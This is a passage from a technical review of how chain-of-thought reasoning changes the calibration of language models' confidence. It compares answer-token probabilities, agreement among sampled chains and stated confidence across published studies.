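The first is the chance that the model will solve the question, so it is the same whichever chain follows. The second is the chance that one finished answer is right, which can differ from chain to chain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that stated confidence varied more across 16 chains for the same question than across repeated ratings of one fixed chain and its answer. The repeated ratings still varied somewhat, so a single stated number is partly noise.

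### Agreement confidence

To measure agreement, the researcher asks the same question K times, with random sampling so that the responses can differ, and counts how many reach a given answer:

$$\text{agreement}(a) = \frac{\text{number of responses that answer } a}{K}$$

Measuring confidence by agreement among K sampled responses also needs only text, but it takes K times as much computation as one response. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common answer to raise accuracy. They suggested that this answer's share of the responses could also serve as a measure of confidence. Xiong and colleagues instead count how many other responses match a given answer, which gives a confidence for that answer even if it is in the minority.

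Open-ended questions require a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer.

Agreement estimates how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. For a direct answer to a multiple-choice question, that is just the letter's probability, because a model that gives B a probability of 0.6 will output B in about 60% of random samples. Tian and colleagues relied on this when they estimated the answer probabilities of closed models from ten samples each. Once the model reasons first, however, agreement and answer-token probability measure different things:

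| Reading | Direct answering | Reasoning-first answering | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | $p(a \mid x)$ | $p(a \mid x, z)$ | Token probabilities, one response |
| Probability of "True" | $p(\text{True} \mid x, a)$ | $p(\text{True} \mid x, z, a)$ if the chain stays in the prompt | Token probabilities, or many replies to the true-or-false question |
| Stated confidence | A number written after x and a | A number written after x, z and a | Text only |
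| Agreement confidence | Estimate of $p(a \mid x)$ | Estimate of $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$ | Text only, many responses |

### One chain and the average over chains

*PiCSAR* (2025), which describes a method for choosing among several chains, splits the probability of a reasoning-first response into two factors:

$$p(z, a \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this particular chain, and the second is the probability of the answer given that chain. Answer-token probability measures only the second. In Kojima and colleagues' tank question, the chain of thought ended at 120,000 litres, after which the letter D was almost the only sensible continuation. If the model had converted cubic metres wrongly and arrived at 12,000 litres, C would have been just as natural. Most of the uncertainty was in the conversion, and the probability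 of the final letter doesn't include it. Welch and colleagues call this effect implicit answer conditioning.

The overall probability that reasoning leads to answer a is an average over all possible chains, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

$$\bar{p}(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

There are too many possible chains to sum over, so agreement confidence estimates the sum by sampling. Likely chains are sampled more often, so counting already gives each chain the right weight. Also weighting each response by its probability would count that probability twice and favour short responses. When Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM on GSM8K, accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted majority vote. After they adjusted the probabilities for length, accuracy was 74.1%, because the adjusted probabilities were nearly equal across responses.

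With enough samples, the estimate becomes exact only if the researcher samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Nakkiran and colleagues did so. Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM at 0.7, which favours likely tokens and so tends to raise agreement between samples.

A single chain can make its answer nearly certain while the chains disagree with one another. In general, the average confidence of single chains is never lower than the confidence of the averaged distribution:

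$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \max_a p(a \mid x, z) \;\ge\; \max_a \bar{p}(a \mid x)$$

The two sides are equal only if one answer is the top choice, or tied for it, in every chain. Disagreement also limits accuracy, because on any one question a randomly chosen chain cannot be right more often than chains reach the most common answer. Chains that are nearly certain but disagree must therefore be overconfident on average, whatever the right answer is. Chains that all agree can also be overconfident, because they may share the same mistake.

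### A worked example with two options

Suppose a question has two options, 70% of a model's chains lead to A and 30% to B, and each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.98. The averaged probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692, or about 70%. Suppose also that, across many such questions, the option most chains lead to is right 70% of the time.

If the model writes one chain per question, it picks the favoured option 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. It picks the other option 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those cases. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, although its confidence is always 0.98. A majority vote over many chains nearly always picks the favoured option.

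| Method | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, answer-token probability | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Majority of many chains, agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |

Voting removes 12 of the 40 points of overconfidence by raising accuracy. The other 28 disappear because agreement among the chains gives a lower, better-calibrated confidence, which doesn't require changing any answers. A researcher could keep the single chain's answer and use the share of chains that agree with it, 0.70 or 0.30, as its confidence. Accuracy would stay at 58%, average confidence would fall to match it, and AUROC would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

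These figures assume a large number of chains. With only ten, the wrong side sometimes wins by chance, and the winner's share is slightly too high on average. If ties are broken at random, the majority answer is right about 66% of the time, while average agreement is 71%.

The example also assumes that an answer's share of the chains equals its chance of being right, which may not hold for real models. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the responses, so agreement was underconfident. If the favoured option in the example were right 98% of the time, the majority answer would be 98% accurate with only 70% agreement. A single chain would still be overconfident, since its answer would be right 69% of the time.

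The comparison with direct answering is also limited, because the probability $p(a \mid x)$ that a model assigns to an answer without reasoning need not equal the average over its chains. The prompts differ, and one of them includes an instruction to skip the reasoning. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments on MultiArith, text-davinci-002 was 61 points more accurate when it reasoned first. If the two distributions had been the same, the most probable direct answer would also have been the most common answer among the chains, so such a large difference would have been very unlikely.

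A rise in answer-token probability after reasoning can therefore have two causes. Suppose a model assigns an answer a probability of 0.60 when it responds directly and 0.98 after a chain of thought that reaches that answer, as 75% of its chains do. The increase from 0.60 to 0.75 occurs because the model reaches the answer more often with reasoning, which may be justified if reasoning makes it more accurate. The remaining increase, from 0.75 to 0.98, comes from reading the probability after a single chain.

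### The effect of training on human feedback

Calibration also depends on the model's training. A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions and tune it on human feedback, which raises the probability of responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU for the pretrained model and 0.074 after the later training, about ten times as high. Both figures cover the probabilities of all four answer letters, including those near zero, so they aren't comparable with ECEs for chosen answers alone.

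The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions that look alike to the model, and B to the rest, and that the model gives A a probability p. Pretraining minimizes the average log loss, which is lowest when p matches the true frequency:

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p) \quad \text{is smallest at } p = 0.7$$

Training that gives a reward of 1 for each right answer maximizes a different quantity:

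$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) \quad \text{is largest at } p = 1$$

The expected reward is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1. Always choosing A gives the higher reward, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though A is wrong on 30% of the questions. Tian and colleagues give essentially the same explanation for training on human feedback, which rewards preferred responses and not just correct ones. They say that this training concentrates probability on the most preferred answers rather than matching frequencies. In their comparison, it generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities.

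If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on example answers should harm calibration less, since it minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence by agreement among 50 responses. The pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimization also produced the worst calibration of the four methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

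Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their human-feedback models on three sets of questions. This flattens the probabilities, so that with two options 0.98 becomes about 0.83. Raising the temperature would not be enough for the single chains in the worked example, which are right only 58% of the time. It could lower their average confidence to 58%, but every answer would still have the same confidence, so a user could not tell which ones to check.

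Using a pretrained model does not avoid the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. The researchers argue that pretraining produces calibrated answers when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up with each answer. A model can plausibly do this for the capital of France, but in a long calculation it usually cannot predict its answer until it has done the work.

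## Answer probabilities after reasoning

A model usually gives its chosen letter a higher probability when it reasons first than when it answers directly. Fu and colleagues measured the difference on all 57 subjects of MMLU, which contain more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters (LLaMA3.1-8B, LLaMA3.2-11B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B) and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model answered with both prompts described earlier, one asking for a direct answer and one asking for reasoning first.

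### Higher confidence, especially in wrong answers

With reasoning, average confidence and accuracy rose for all seven models. Higher accuracy would raise average confidence by itself, because models tend to be more confident when they are right, but confidence also rose on wrong answers, and by more than on right ones. The probabilities also became more concentrated near 1, again more strongly for wrong answers.

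Part of this contrast may be a ceiling effect, because right answers started with higher confidence and had less room to rise. Suppose that reasoning raises average confidence from 0.90 to 0.96 on right answers and from 0.70 to 0.88 on wrong ones. The rise is three times as large on wrong answers, but both rises cover 60% of the distance to 1. The wrong answers before and after reasoning also come from partly different questions, since reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. The contrast still matters to a user, because the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in this example shrinks from 20 points to 8. Fu and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether confidence becomes worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

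Over all questions, ECE rose for five of the seven models and fell for the two from OpenAI. The table shows four of the models, and its last two columns give the same-answer comparison.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning first | Same answers, direct | Same answers, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
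| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

LLaMA3.1-8B became more accurate with reasoning, but its confidence rose so much more that its ECE more than doubled. For the OpenAI models, accuracy rose more than confidence. Their Brier scores also improved, from 0.46 to 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.28 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o for reasoning would therefore produce more correct answers and better-calibrated probabilities.

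Confidence rose in nearly every subject. The largest increases were mostly in science, although "global facts" was also among the top ten. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly changed accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably. Reasoning is least useful in these subjects because it makes wrong answers harder to spot without producing more correct ones.

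### What the same-answer comparison leaves open

On the questions where both prompts led to the same answer, ECE rose for all seven models. The Brier score rose for six and stayed at 0.17 for GPT-4o. Assuming the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence in these answers rose by 15 percentage points for the two LLaMA models, 9 for Yi, 7 for Mistral, and 2 for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

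This rules out two simple explanations, higher accuracy and a switch to answers that are easier for the model to support. Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself causes the overconfidence. This is slightly stronger than the comparison supports, because the prompts also differ in their instructions, worked examples and amount of text before the answer letter. Replacing the chain of thought with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these causes.

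The comparison also cannot show how the effect works, or how much of the rise comes from reading the probability after a single chain instead of averaging over many. Its scope is limited because the test is not strictly zero-shot, all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The effect was also much smaller in GPT-4o than in the LLaMA models. Estimating its size in current models requires newer evidence.

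### Earlier evidence from worked examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, had already linked written explanations to overconfidence. They also used answer-token probability, taking the highest probability among the possible answers. They tested the first LLaMA models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and put between zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. On four sets of reasoning questions, each example contained a written explanation before its answer, which led the model to write one too. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model were:

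| Test | Accuracy, no examples | ECE, no examples | Accuracy, four examples | ECE, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 35.6% | 0.048 | 64.4% | 0.283 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6% | 0.036 | 64.8% | 0.206 |
| World Tree | 53.4% | 0.112 | 64.6% | 0.206 |
| StrategyQA | 45.0% | 0.204 | 67.2% | 0.161 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model's average confidence without examples must have been at most about 40%, because average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. With four examples, the model was consistently overconfident, so its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about the ECE and was close to 93%. Confidence therefore rose by more than 50 points, while accuracy rose by 29.

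One printed answer shows that such confidence can rest on faulty reasoning. The question is what a curious person who is blind and paralyzed would do, and the expected answer is "analyse". The 30-billion-parameter model wrote that such a person could not hear the news because they were blind, but could "go somewhere to see things", and it gave this wrong option a probability of 0.97. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the same option with a probability of 0.50.

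However, Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of reasoning, because they did not compare prompts that had the same number of examples with and without explanations. Adding the examples changed the number of demonstrations and the answer format as well as introducing explanations. Examples can raise ECE even without explanations. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single example with no explanation raised the same model's ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. Calibration also improved on StrategyQA, so the results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues but support them only weakly.

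### Predicting an answer from the model's own text

Fu and colleagues suggest that confidence rises because the model predicts its answer from the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning supports one option, that option's letter becomes a likely next token, as D did in the tank question. They compare this with a psychological finding that people become more confident in an answer after explaining it. They offer the comparison only as an analogy and ran no experiments with people.

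Bayes' rule shows why a model's own reasoning can make it overconfident. For two options A and B, a question x and a chain of thought z,

$$\frac{p(A \mid x, z)}{p(B \mid x, z)} = \frac{\bar{p}(A \mid x)}{\bar{p}(B \mid x)} \times \frac{p(z \mid x, A)}{p(z \mid x, B)}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the probability averaged over chains. The last factor is how much more often the model writes this chain in responses that end in A than in responses that end in B. In the earlier example with two options, the averaged odds are about 2.2 to 1 and the odds after one chain that leads to A are 49 to 1, so the factor is about 22. But this factor measures how well the chain predicts the model's answer. A calibrated probability would need to know how much more often the model writes such a chain when A is actually right. In that example, 70% of chains lead to A whether or not A is right, so the chain should not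 have changed the odds at all.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's own text can raise its confidence without adding evidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability of its choice. They then asked for a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer in the conversation, and in others it saw "xx" instead. The second prompt could also include advice from a fictitious second model.

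When the model received no advice, it had learned nothing new, so its confidence should have stayed the same. Its confidence did stay the same when the first answer was hidden, with an average overconfidence of 0.001, but average overconfidence was 0.210 when the answer was visible. The model never changed a visible answer unless the advice contradicted it.

Simple copying does not explain why the model rarely changes its answer. In a further test, the model had to pick which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted answers in 74.5% of trials and its own answers in 8.8%, which shows that its final answer still depended on the question.

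In Kumaran and colleagues' test, when the first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. A chain of thought that raises objections might therefore reduce confidence, perhaps too much. The test involved only an answer without reasoning, so it shows that self-conditioning can inflate answer probabilities but not how much of Fu and colleagues' result self-conditioning explains.

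In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models solutions to GSM8K problems in which the calculations were correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from several model families, followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%.

In a second test, Garcia introduced errors into the last third of solutions. The errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points when the solutions ended with an explicit answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the answer line. A small model's final answer thus depends heavily on any answer already in the text. Welch and colleagues found a similar effect on confidence in vision-language models. Hiding mentions of the answer in the chain restored most of the models' lost ability to rank right answers above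 wrong ones.

Garcia measured the models' answers rather than their probabilities, and the models read solutions they had not written. The results for larger models also count against a simple version of the explanation, since Qwen 2.5-32B hardly ever followed a stated answer that contradicted the calculation. In normal use, though, a chain of thought and its conclusion usually agree. A large model that correctly follows its own mistaken calculation will still be confident in the wrong answer.

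### Settling on an answer early

A model may also settle on an answer before it reasons and then write a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probes predicted which of two answers the model would give, using its activations at the final colon, before it had written any reasoning.

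For five small models, the probes separated the two answers with an AUC above 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgements and 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning raised accuracy on logical deduction by as much as 24 points, so the answer on that task seems to form during the reasoning.

The activations that the probes read also influenced the model's answer. When the researchers pushed these activations towards the opposite answer while the model reasoned, the answer changed more often than after an equally large push in a random direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the answer that the researchers had steered it towards.

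Two further interventions tested whether the final answer needed the written reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that led to the wrong answer had a much larger effect, changing more than half of the answers on anachronisms for every model. The models hardly needed reasoning for that task, yet they often followed misleading reasoning, so later text can change an answer even when a model settles on it early.

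In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) stopped the reasoning after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability of the option the model would finally choose. Most of their questions came from tests on which reasoning improves accuracy little or not at all. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer by the end in only 25% of cases. Their probabilities stayed mostly flat, with small rises that reinforced the first answer. Fu and colleagues found a similar small rise in confidence for unchanged answers in GPT-4o. The probabilities moved more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

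By contrast, models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's written output changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, and the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the chain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that these models needed the whole chain. However, a chain usually states its conclusion in the last step, so part of the jump may come from the model reading its own answer.

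A chain can also raise a model's confidence in an answer for reasons that do not appear in the text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to some questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In some of the models trained on a stronger model's output, the probability of the suggested answer rose during the reasoning even when the text contained no reference to the hint. A user who read the chain would see arguments for the answer and rising confidence, but no sign that the hint had influenced both.

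Early commitment is much less common in mathematics. Garcia found it in fewer than 5% of cases on GSM8K. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied harder problems with three recent reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. The probability of the answer usually jumped in a single step. For gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 test, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

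The jump came at different points in different models. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. After the jump, further reasoning had little effect on the probability, even when the text expressed doubt, which may lower a reader's confidence in the answer, or announced a check, which may raise it.

To test this further, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed numbers after it. The comparison is uneven because in the second case the model could still read the unaltered reasoning before the jump. The results of cutting the reasoning short don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

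Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which reasoning had clearly helped, which excluded questions the model could already answer, so these results do not mean that the reasoning was unnecessary. Before the jump, the model sometimes assigned a fairly high probability to an answer that it later changed. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69 in gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 responses. Stopping the model at such a point would have produced a fairly confident answer that further reasoning would soon have replaced.

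Settling on an answer early does not make it more likely to be right. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, and notes that the preference can stabilize on a wrong answer.

Early commitment alone cannot explain why confidence rises, because a model that had fully settled on an answer before reasoning should already have given it a high probability when answering directly. The reasoning must add something. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical account of what that might be, though for stated confidence rather than answer-token probability. In this account, each later token tends to support the model's first hypothesis, and confidence grows with the consistency of the text. The hypothesis itself stays fixed, so the chance of being right does not change.

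The proof is only a sketch and has a gap. Its suggested measure of consistency is the share of tokens that support the first hypothesis. If each new token supports it with the same probability, the expected share stays constant as the chain grows. Confidence would rise only if support became more likely as the text grew, which may be true but needs evidence. The account also omits the temporary answers that Scalena and colleagues observed.

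The pattern across MMLU subjects suggests that the main cause of the rise in confidence varies by subject. Early commitment to an answer fits the results for history and moral disputes, where reasoning rarely improves the answer. It fits science less well, because models seem to do much of the work there during the reasoning. Science also had most of the largest rises in confidence, and a better explanation for those is that the model has already calculated a result and only has to find the matching letter.

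### Fluent reasoning and sound reasoning

If supporting text raises confidence, the quality of that text should matter. Fu and colleagues give two examples that conflict on this. In one, the question asks which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then chose bradycardia. The answer was right, and its probability was about 10 points higher than without reasoning, although the reasoning did not support it.

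In the other example, the model had to say whether two actions were morally wrong. It argued coherently that telling a two-year-old to leave and never come back was not wrong, and so chose the incorrect option with a probability of 94%. When its reasoning was correct, the probability of the chosen option was typically above 99%. This small difference suggests that answer probabilities after reasoning can still contain some information about errors, though two selected examples cannot show how much.

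*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning quality more systematically. Models judged whether an answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. Their verdicts show how reasoning affects a model's acceptance of the same answer, although they are yes-or-no judgments rather than answer-token probabilities.

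Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. When it judged these answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. The published error rates imply that its acceptance rate rose from about 50% to 86% for wrong answers and from about 84% to 96% for right ones. As with Fu and colleagues' probabilities, the rise was larger for wrong answers, though the rate for wrong answers also had more room to rise. Acceptance was similarly high when models judged their own answers immediately after giving them.

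Stronger judges responded differently to the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43.0% of the same answers without reasoning and 18.8% with it. By the same calculation, its acceptance rate fell from about 29% to 8% for wrong answers and from about 91% to 56% for right ones. Reasoning made this judge stricter overall and better at finding errors. However, when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading it, possibly because DeepSeek's mistakes looked more plausible.

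Tu and colleagues separated fluency from accuracy by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit around the Sun. These made the text less coherent without making it false. In a new set of answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.0% without reasoning and 91.0% with the original reasoning. Putting the irrelevant statements at the beginning eliminated this increase, lowering acceptance to 61.0%. False statements in the same place lowered it to 47.6%.

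Fluency therefore seems to affect acceptance separately from truth, at least for this judge. But irrelevant statements may also signal to a judge that something has gone wrong, as GPT-4o's results suggest. It accepted 50.6% of the answers without reasoning and 48.6% with the original reasoning, but only 18.4% when the irrelevant statements came first. Losing a boost from fluent text would not explain a drop so far below the rate without reasoning. Position also mattered, since Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0% of the answers and GPT-4o 39.2% when the same true statements came at the end.

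## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Reasoning tends to raise answer-token probabilities, but a model's stated confidence may behave differently, because nothing forces it to match those probabilities. Two 2023 studies compared stated confidence with and without a chain of thought, and their results seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues found that large models can state fairly well-calibrated confidence and that reasoning makes little difference to it. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was badly calibrated, but that a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt cut GPT-3.5's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.41 to about 0.25.

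### Factual questions

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They used GPT-4 to check whether the trivia answers matched the reference answers, and GPT-3.5 to check the answers on the other two sets. The tested model gave its confidence either with its answer (one turn) or in reply to a second prompt (two turns). The table shows GPT-3.5's ECE.

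| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, no reasoning | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two turns, no reasoning | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two turns, reasoning before the answer | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| One turn, four guesses with a probability for each | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One turn, a phrase instead of a number | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| No stated confidence, agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |

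With two turns, reasoning lowered ECE by 0.01 to 0.02. Splitting the request into two turns had raised ECE by 0.04 to 0.11, so the plain one-turn prompt still had a lower ECE than two turns with reasoning. Even the small gain from reasoning is doubtful, because ECE was higher with reasoning on all three datasets when the researchers rescaled the confidence values to fit the data (for example, 0.246 against 0.203 on SciQ).

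Tian and colleagues tested three prompts that placed the reasoning at different points. In the first, the model wrote its reasoning, answer and confidence in a single response. In the second, it reasoned and answered in one turn and stated its confidence in the next. In the third, it answered without reasoning in the first turn, then reasoned and stated its confidence in the second, so the reasoning could affect its confidence but not its answer. None of the three prompts noticeably improved calibration on any of the question sets.

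This was a limited test of reasoning. The two-turn prompt's template specified a one-sentence explanation, the researchers tested only GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought, and reasoning seldom helps a model recall a fact. Tian and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for arithmetic or other reasoning tasks.

To express confidence in words, the model chose a phrase from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's phrases were better calibrated than its single numbers on all three datasets. GPT-4's phrases were better on SciQ and TruthfulQA but worse on TriviaQA, so neither form is clearly better.

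### Reasoning tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested the zero-shot instruction on tasks where it can help more. In their direct prompt, they asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 and forbade any explanation. In their reasoning prompt, they asked for a step-by-step analysis first and ended with a version of Kojima and colleagues' sentence. Both prompts use a single turn. The table gives GPT-3.5's results, with the direct prompt before each arrow and the reasoning prompt after it. The last column is the sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

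| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28 → 80 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 94 → 90 |
| Date understanding | 47 → 73 | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 95 → 96 |
| StrategyQA | 66 → 68 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 92 → 90 |
| Professional law | 46 → 52 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 90 → 89 |
| Business ethics | 67 → 61 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 90 → 91 |
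| Mean | 51 → 67 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 92 → 91 |

Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, where mean AUROC is about 0.56 with either prompt. In both sets of figures, reasoning changed accuracy but not how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 stated about 90% confidence with or without reasoning, so these real data nearly match the constant-confidence case. ECE fell where accuracy rose, and on business ethics, where reasoning lowered accuracy by 6 points, ECE rose by 0.07.

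GPT-4's results on GSM8K are more extreme. With the reasoning prompt, it gave 100% confidence to every answer and was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the direct prompt, it got far fewer answers right and its ECE was 0.31, but its AUROC was 0.81, so its confidence was a useful guide to which answers were wrong.

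One possible explanation is that a model answering immediately can recognize problems that are too long to solve without written steps. Writing out the steps makes many of these problems solvable, and the remaining mistakes are slips the model did not notice as it made them. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Clustering between 80% and 100%

Stated confidence can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones if a model uses only a few values. Xiong and colleagues found that when they used the direct prompt with four models on five tests, most confidence values fell between 80% and 100%, usually on multiples of 5. They suggest that the models imitate how people write about confidence, since similar patterns appear in training text. Dai and Wang later found that three values make up most of a model's responses, which shows that the pattern has persisted.

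A chain of thought does not spread out the stated confidence values. After reasoning, GPT-3 was right between 45% and 68% of the time on five tests, but its implied average confidence was between 97% and 100%. The average AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, slightly worse than the 0.55 for the probability of the answer tokens in the same responses. Telling GPT-3.5 before the reasoning prompt that it was "a cautious GPT" did not help either. Its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.27 when it was told it was confident.

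Confidence scores also cluster when models answer directly, so reasoning is not the cause of the clustering. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models to judge 250 logical arguments without explanation and then rate their confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a score of 100, although only about 62% to 70% were right. Mistral Large 2 gave a score of 100 to 79% of its answers and 95 to the rest.

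The scores were more informative on a second task, about cause and effect. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 95, and 60% of the time when it stated less. But when Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds on the same questions, GPT-4o gave even odds 55% of the time, which would mean a confidence of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 72% at or above 95 and 71% below it, so its scores were almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

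### Why the two early studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues disagree with Xiong and colleagues about how good stated confidence is, and the wording of their prompts explains much of the disagreement. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, ran prompts from both studies on the same ten sets of questions with 11 models. Tian and colleagues' one-turn prompt, which asks for the probability that a guess is correct, produced better-calibrated numbers than Xiong and colleagues' direct prompt, which asks for confidence in an answer. The difference was largest for large models.

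Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained most when the prompt simply asked for the probability that the answer was correct. More elaborate prompts often made their confidence worse. Larger models gained most from a prompt that combined the request for a probability with a longer description of the score and five examples. With that prompt, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 points on average.

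Xiong and colleagues and Tian and colleagues appear to disagree about reasoning largely because they used different tasks. Xiong and colleagues report large falls in ECE on GSM8K and date understanding, where reasoning raised accuracy by 52 and 26 points. On their other three tests, accuracy changed by about 6 points or less, and ECE fell on two and rose on one, by at most 0.07. Factual recall is more like these three tests, and Tian and colleagues found that ECE changed by at most 0.02 there. The two papers may define ECE differently, so the sizes of these changes are only roughly comparable, but both sets of results are consistent with a model's stated confidence hardly changing when it reasons.

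Yang, Tsai and Yamada found the same insensitivity across questions and models. Average accuracy ranged from about 50% on the hardest set of questions to 90% on the easiest, while stated confidence stayed high throughout. Larger models were better calibrated, mostly because they were more accurate and partly because they were less overconfident.

### Several guesses, separate steps and fresh sessions

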